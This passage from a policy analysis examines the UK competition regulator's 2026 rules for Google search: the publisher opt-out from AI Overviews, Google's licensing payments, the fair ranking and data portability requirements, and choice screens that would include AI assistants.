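
A newspaper that opts out alone gives up its share of the 10 clicks on cited sources and gains nothing in return, because Google can still write the summary from rivals' pages and readers who see it still click fewer of the ordinary results. Those clicks would rise from 8 to 15 only if the summary disappeared, and for most subjects that would require a great many publishers to opt out.

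Such a boycott would also be hard to sustain. If every other site opted out and the summary cited only this newspaper, it could collect all 10 of those clicks on top of its 8 ordinary ones, for a total of 18, compared with 15 if it joined the boycott. Some people at the Press Gazette event worried that publishers would abandon a boycott for short-term cash.

*Opt-out remedies will not fix AI overviews* (Cohen and Davies, 2026) argues that an opt-out does not protect publishers' business models, and the numbers support this. They give less support to the idea that trying the control is dangerous. On these figures, the newspaper loses one click in nine if it opts out alone, a fairly small loss for an experiment unless it also loses its place in Top Stories. The table leaves out exclusive stories, which Google cannot easily replace.

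### Payment for staying in

Google has meanwhile begun paying some publishers. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* announced a licensing deal with Google for a "series of AI pilot projects", according to PPC Land's *Google says letting publishers skip AI Overviews is a huge engineering challenge*. Google also pays roughly 100 publishers based on how much their content contributes to AI answers, according to The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews*.

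Most of the known payments are small. Several small and midsize publishers said they received about 0.1% of their advertising revenue, or £1,000 for a site with £1 million of advertising. *Google tests AI payments to publishers, but payouts vary widely* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that some smaller sites had earned less than $1,000 over several months, while one early participant was on course for more than $1 million a year. Content on subjects with keen audiences and little competing coverage, such as anime and gaming, tended to earn more. This is consistent with Google paying more for content it cannot easily replace, but Google has not explained its formula in detail.

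In late June the *New York Post* reported that Google had threatened to exclude publishers from its pilot deals if they opted out of AI Overviews, as Tobitt noted. Part of this would follow from the scheme's design, since a site that opts out supplies nothing to AI Overviews for Google to pay for. It would be more troubling if Google also refused to pay such a site for material used in the Gemini assistant, because publishers can allow or refuse that use separately.

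The rule may allow Google to pay publishers to stay in its AI answers. It forbids penalties in ordinary search results for publishers that opt out, but does not mention payment. The CMA also said that Google may promote the benefits of inclusion and negotiate an agreement with a publisher about its use of the controls. There is a good reason to allow this, since a ban on payment would stop publishers from selling their consent to Google. But it also lets Google offer modest sums to publishers one at a time, and each payment makes opting out less attractive.

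Google is also trying to make its AI features more useful to publishers. It has made links more prominent and added carousels of timely articles. Abu-Fadel reported that David Buttle, the founder of SPUR, a coalition of news publishers working on standards for AI companies, thinks Google wants to send publishers just enough traffic to keep them from leaving or demanding other compensation.

### The European Commission's investigation

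The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, opened its own investigation on 9 December 2025. According to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*, the Commission is examining whether Google distorts competition by using publishers' content in AI Overviews and AI Mode without paying them fairly or giving them a meaningful way to refuse. Google objected that the investigation risked stifling innovation. The case was still open on 1 October 2026, when Abu-Fadel described it as covering payment and whether publishers can refuse AI use without losing access to search.

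Forrest worried that the UK's opt-out would become the EU's model and that Google would use it to argue against tougher rules. Now that the opt-out is available worldwide, Google can respond better on publishers' right to refuse than it could when the case began. The release helps it much less with the complaint about compensation, and the CMA has not yet decided whether to act on that issue.

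## Fair ranking, data portability and choice screens, January to December 2026

On 17 June 2026, two weeks after the publisher rule, the CMA imposed two more rules, one on how Google ranks websites and one on moving search data to other companies. It rewrote its proposal on choice screens and consulted on it again in September.

### What counts as fair ranking

According to the CMA's final decision, *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026), publishers suspected Google of moving sites up or down its results for unfair reasons. They also complained that Google changed its ranking systems with too little warning, paid too little attention to the effects on other markets and gave them no effective way to object. The CMA thought that this mistrust could deter investment and that surprise changes caused businesses avoidable costs.

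The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* sets the binding requirements for fair ranking. When Google ranks unpaid results for people in the UK, it may not consider whether a site advertises with it, has another commercial arrangement with it, has opted out of its AI features or has exercised legal rights against it. Google must also judge its own products by the same objective criteria as equivalent products from other companies. These requirements do not cover advertisements.

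The fair ranking requirement does not cover the design of features such as Google's flights panel, so Google may fill the panel entirely with its own flight data. But when Google decides whether to put the panel above a link to a flight comparison site, it must apply the same criteria to both, such as relevance and quality, according to the CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement*.

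The rule also covers how Google ranks and presents sources inside AI Overviews and AI Mode, and where it places those features relative to ordinary links. Placement matters to publishers because summaries at the top of the page cause nearly all the lost clicks. But Google can still put a summary there if it can show that the summary belongs there under its usual criteria, so the rule may not change how search pages look very much.

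Some respondents wanted an explicit ban on favouring publishers that license content to Google for AI. The CMA replied that the wording already covered this. Publishers that Google pays to appear in AI answers should therefore get no better position in them than publishers it does not pay.

Others asked the CMA to define "objective" by standards that outsiders could check. It refused, saying the plain meaning was clear enough. The meaning is less clear than the CMA suggests. Two unbiased engineers could disagree about whether a long article is better than a short one, and Google will still make that choice.

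Google's main success was an exemption for new features. It argued that it needs time to test where a new feature belongs on the page, and might otherwise launch fewer features in the UK. The January draft had recognised the problem only in its interpretative notes. In June the CMA put the exemption in the rule itself, giving Google up to six months in which it need not treat a new feature and rivals' equivalents alike. The exemption does not let Google favour advertisers or punish sites that opt out. Google also wanted it to cover improvements to existing features, but for those it must ask the CMA first.

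A publishers' representative quoted in Press Gazette's *CMA says Google rankings must be fairer and more transparent* said six months gave Google "too much room", given how quickly AI is changing search. The representative also objected that the CMA would judge Google's processes rather than the resulting rankings. Judging results alone would be difficult, because every ranking change reduces somebody's traffic. But a policy that looks neutral can still badly hurt one kind of business, and a description of Google's procedures may not reveal that harm.

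### Warnings and complaints

In January the CMA suggested at least 30 business days' notice, about six weeks, of any important ranking change. The final rule keeps that period for changes that publishers can do something about, which would probably have included Google's policy against sites that interfere with the browser's back button. For other significant changes that Google can explain, the minimum is 15 business days. The CMA gave the example of BERT, a language model that Google added to search in 2019 to interpret queries better and that websites could have done little to prepare for.

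Some publishers had asked for three to six months' notice of major changes. Google warned that delays would expose users to spam and malware for longer. This risk seems manageable, since Google had announced the back-button policy two months before enforcing it, and routine improvements need no notice.

Google was also concerned that explaining its systems would help people manipulate them, and the CMA largely accepted this. Google must publish its ranking criteria and policies, and the purpose of each important change, but not the "proxy signals" it uses to calculate scores or anything that could lead to manipulation. It may also withhold commercial information whose disclosure might significantly harm its business, but it must then tell the CMA what it left out and why. Google has no equivalent duty when it withholds information to prevent manipulation, although a publisher would find that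 reason just as hard to check.

The complaints process changed more. The January draft would have required Google to investigate whether a policy was harming a UK market and publish a report. Google objected that this was the regulator's job, and the CMA agreed. Google must now collect feedback from publishers on each important change. If at least 50 different publishers complain within 30 business days of the end of the rollout, Google has 15 business days to send the CMA the details. The CMA then decides whether to discuss remedies with Google.

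Google had proposed the figure of 50, but wanted to count only complaints about similar issues. The CMA dropped that condition and counts each brand separately, so a newspaper group with 50 local titles could reach the threshold alone. A market with only a dozen ticket-comparison sites would have too few brands to reach it. The CMA can still take up a change on its own initiative, and it will probably have to do so for small markets and for harm that takes months to appear.

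Complaints that are only about one site's position relative to another do not count. A publisher can ask for an individual review if Google staff have taken "manual action" against it, such as for spam, and the CMA expects Google to give a substantive answer within 14 business days. If Google has manually removed the site from its index, the publisher can also use an alternative dispute process, which Google already offers in the EU. Publishers had wanted similar rights against automated demotions, which are much more common, but Google said that logging a complaint about every ranking change would be unworkable. Without them, most publishers that lose traffic have no individual remedy.

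As with the publisher rule, the CMA dropped a proposed independent audit and will rely mainly on Google's own reports. The CMA's *Fair ranking CR compliance reporting notice* requires Google to report, for each important change, what it told publishers and when, and the largest share of UK search traffic it used for testing before launch. The testing figure is useful because tests before launch are exempt only if they involve a small part of UK traffic.

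Google said the CMA had underestimated the costs and overstated the benefits. The CMA answered that an increase of less than 0.01% in the value of Google's search service would be enough to cover the rule's costs. Like the CMA's estimate for the publisher rule, this is a break-even figure, not a forecast. The rule takes effect on 17 December 2026.

### Moving one person's search data

The data portability rule was much less controversial. Google already let UK users send their search data to other companies through an application programming interface (API), a way for one program to request data from another. It had built the API to comply with the EU's Digital Markets Act and offered it voluntarily in the UK. The CMA wanted to make this an obligation so that companies could build services on the API without worrying that Google would withdraw it. The CMA received 15 submissions on the plan,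 which Google broadly supported.

Suppose a woman in Leeds has been searching for prams and wants a shopping app to find her discount codes. The app asks permission to obtain her search data, and Google shows her a consent screen. If she agrees, the app requests the data through the API and receives a record of searches she made while signed in to Google. It can then offer her codes for prams. The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* for data portability prohibits Google from charging for the tools.

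The data users can transfer doesn't include searches they made while signed out or anything Google has inferred about them, such as that they are probably expecting a baby. Datapods, a business that uses the API, wanted access to such inferences, according to the CMA's *Data Portability Conduct Requirement* (2026). The CMA refused because this would go further than the EU rule, and consistency with that rule was a large part of its case that the requirement was proportionate. Privacy is also a fair reason to leave inferences out, since users may not know what Google has concluded about them when they agree to send it.

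The consent screen is the main safeguard, and companies that receive data think Google makes it too alarming. One of them, Emerge, objected to a yellow warning sign, which it said Google normally reserves for real danger. The CMA did not order Google to remove the sign, but it expects the screen to give people clear and balanced choices while protecting their privacy and security.

Emerge and the Open Data Institute, an advocacy group, also wanted data in real or near-real time. Under the CMA's notes, Google only has to provide it often enough to meet companies' "reasonable business needs". The CMA deliberately kept this wording flexible, which spares Google an expensive obligation but leaves start-ups unsure what they can demand. The rule has applied since 17 September 2026, and Google will report once a year.

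None of these measures gives a rival search engine bulk data on what millions of people searched for and which links they chose. A rival would want this data most, to improve its results, especially for rare queries that its own users seldom type. It could ask users for their histories one by one, but few would bother and those who did would not be typical. Bulk sharing would require Google to supply many users' data without individual requests. The consumer group Which? wanted the CMA to prioritise further data-sharing requirements, but the CMA has not proposed any.

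### Choice screens, in January and September

Choice screens are meant to weaken Google's hold on the default search box, which most people use without thinking about who provides the results. The January draft included a screen listing search services, a trial period, a simpler default setting on Android and limits on prompts, according to the CMA's *User choice conduct requirement*. It also included an annual screen that users could not skip.

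At the February roundtable, a search engine provider asked about extending the choice screen to other places where people search on Android. The CMA said it had picked the places with the most queries, according to its *Proposed User Choice CR roundtable summary*. It expected that including Chrome on desktop computers and Apple devices would reach another 15 to 35 million users.

Google's *Response to CMA Consultation on Proposed Search Conduct Requirements* (2026) called the choice screen rule disproportionate and the repeated pop-ups annoying. Shaping Competition in the Digital Age, a group of academics, liked the trial period but objected that Google would decide how many services to list.

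The version of 23 September settles that number at a maximum of 12 services, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google faces 12-slot UK search choice screen open to AI assistants*. People would see Google's list when they first used an Android phone or opened Chrome, and on desktop computers and Apple devices they could not skip it. They could also try a new service for at least a week before committing. The trial seems sensible because somebody who has used only Google has little basis for choosing anything else, though a week is not long to get used to a different results page.

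Instead of the annual choice screen, Google would show a small notification once a year, linked to a major Android or Chrome update, which users could dismiss. This addresses much of Google's complaint about pop-ups, but it also makes it easier for people to keep using the same search engine.

### Who gets a place

If 12 or fewer services qualify, all appear in random order. If more qualify, the five most popular always appear and Google draws the other seven at random. *DuckDuckGo says UK choice screen plan leaves 30 million Android phones out* (Rijo, 2026) reports that DuckDuckGo, a rival search engine, objected to this. If 25 services qualified, the 20 outside the top five would compete for seven places and each would appear on only 35% of screens, while Google would presumably appear on all of them.

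For the first six months, Google could measure popularity by downloads from its app store. This favours the big AI assistants, since people who download ChatGPT to write letters count as much as people who download it to search. After six months, popularity would depend on how often people pick each service on the choice screen. A small company has a fair chance of rising into the top five if the CMA divides a service's picks by the number of times it appears. If the CMA counts only the picks, the services that appear every time will have a large advantage.

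DuckDuckGo also said that about 30 million Android phones already in use would never show the list. It considered the scheme weaker than both the January draft and what Google already does in the EU. DuckDuckGo would benefit from a stronger rule, but its point about existing phones is a good one, because people keep their phones for years and the designation lasts only until October 2030.

The other big change is that AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Perplexity can appear on choice screens if they meet criteria including technical and security requirements (CMA, 2026). The CMA said that people increasingly use these services to search, and pointed to the AI features that Google had added to its own search engine since January.

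News publishers had opposed this in the first consultation. The News Media Association, a trade body, argued that assistants send publishers very few visitors and that some AI companies ignore publishers' instructions not to use their pages. It wanted assistants kept off the screen at least until the CMA brought Google's Gemini assistant under the designation. Rijo reported that Guardian Media Group also saw Gemini's exclusion from the designation as a reason to keep AI services off the screen. OpenAI replied that Google's search engine already runs on AI models.

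OpenAI has the better argument about competition, because a list that left out the services people are switching to would be a poor test of Google's hold on users. The September draft is meant to address the publishers' separate concern by requiring every service on the screen to attribute publishers' content fairly and make the source easy to reach. But it would not give publishers the opt-out they now have with Google, so a user who switched to an assistant could take traffic to a service over which publishers have less control.

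The CMA published the responses to the second consultation on 26 October, according to its consultation page. EconoTimes' *Google Challenges UK Plan to Include AI Assistants on Search Choice Screens* (2026) reports that Google still contested including AI assistants and that OpenAI wanted broader criteria. Microsoft, the search engine Ecosia and the *Guardian*'s publisher also responded. *CMA still weighing responses on Google search user choice rule* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the CMA was still analysing the responses on 5 November. The CMA had said it expected to decide by the end of the year.

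### Too little or too much

Earlier choice screens give little reason to expect a large effect. Those in the EU cut market shares by less than 2%, according to KGI, the Georgetown policy centre. A fall of that size would leave Google with close to 90% of UK searches. ICLE, the US research centre that also criticised the publisher rule, called the effects of the Android choice screen and the browser ballot that Microsoft once had to show modest and short-lived.

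KGI thinks the package will fail to open up search because it doesn't address the causes of Google's power. Google could still pay Apple for the default position, and rivals would still lack Google's data. Which? supported the four rules but also wanted the CMA to look at distribution deals like the one with Apple. ICLE, by contrast, thinks weak evidence is a reason not to interrupt people with repeated choice screens. The *Response to Consultation* from CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, likewise called the case for a choice screen weak and the CMA's estimate of its benefits implausible.

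KGI's criticism is persuasive for choice screens and data portability. It applies less to fair ranking, which can help a business that depends on Google even if Google's market share doesn't change. ICLE's evidence counts against asking people the same question every year, but it comes from screens without a trial period and from a time before AI assistants were serious alternatives. A screen that offers ChatGPT might therefore lead more people to switch from Google than the old ones did. But many of them could go to another very large AI company, and the small search engines that have campaigned for choice screens might gain little.
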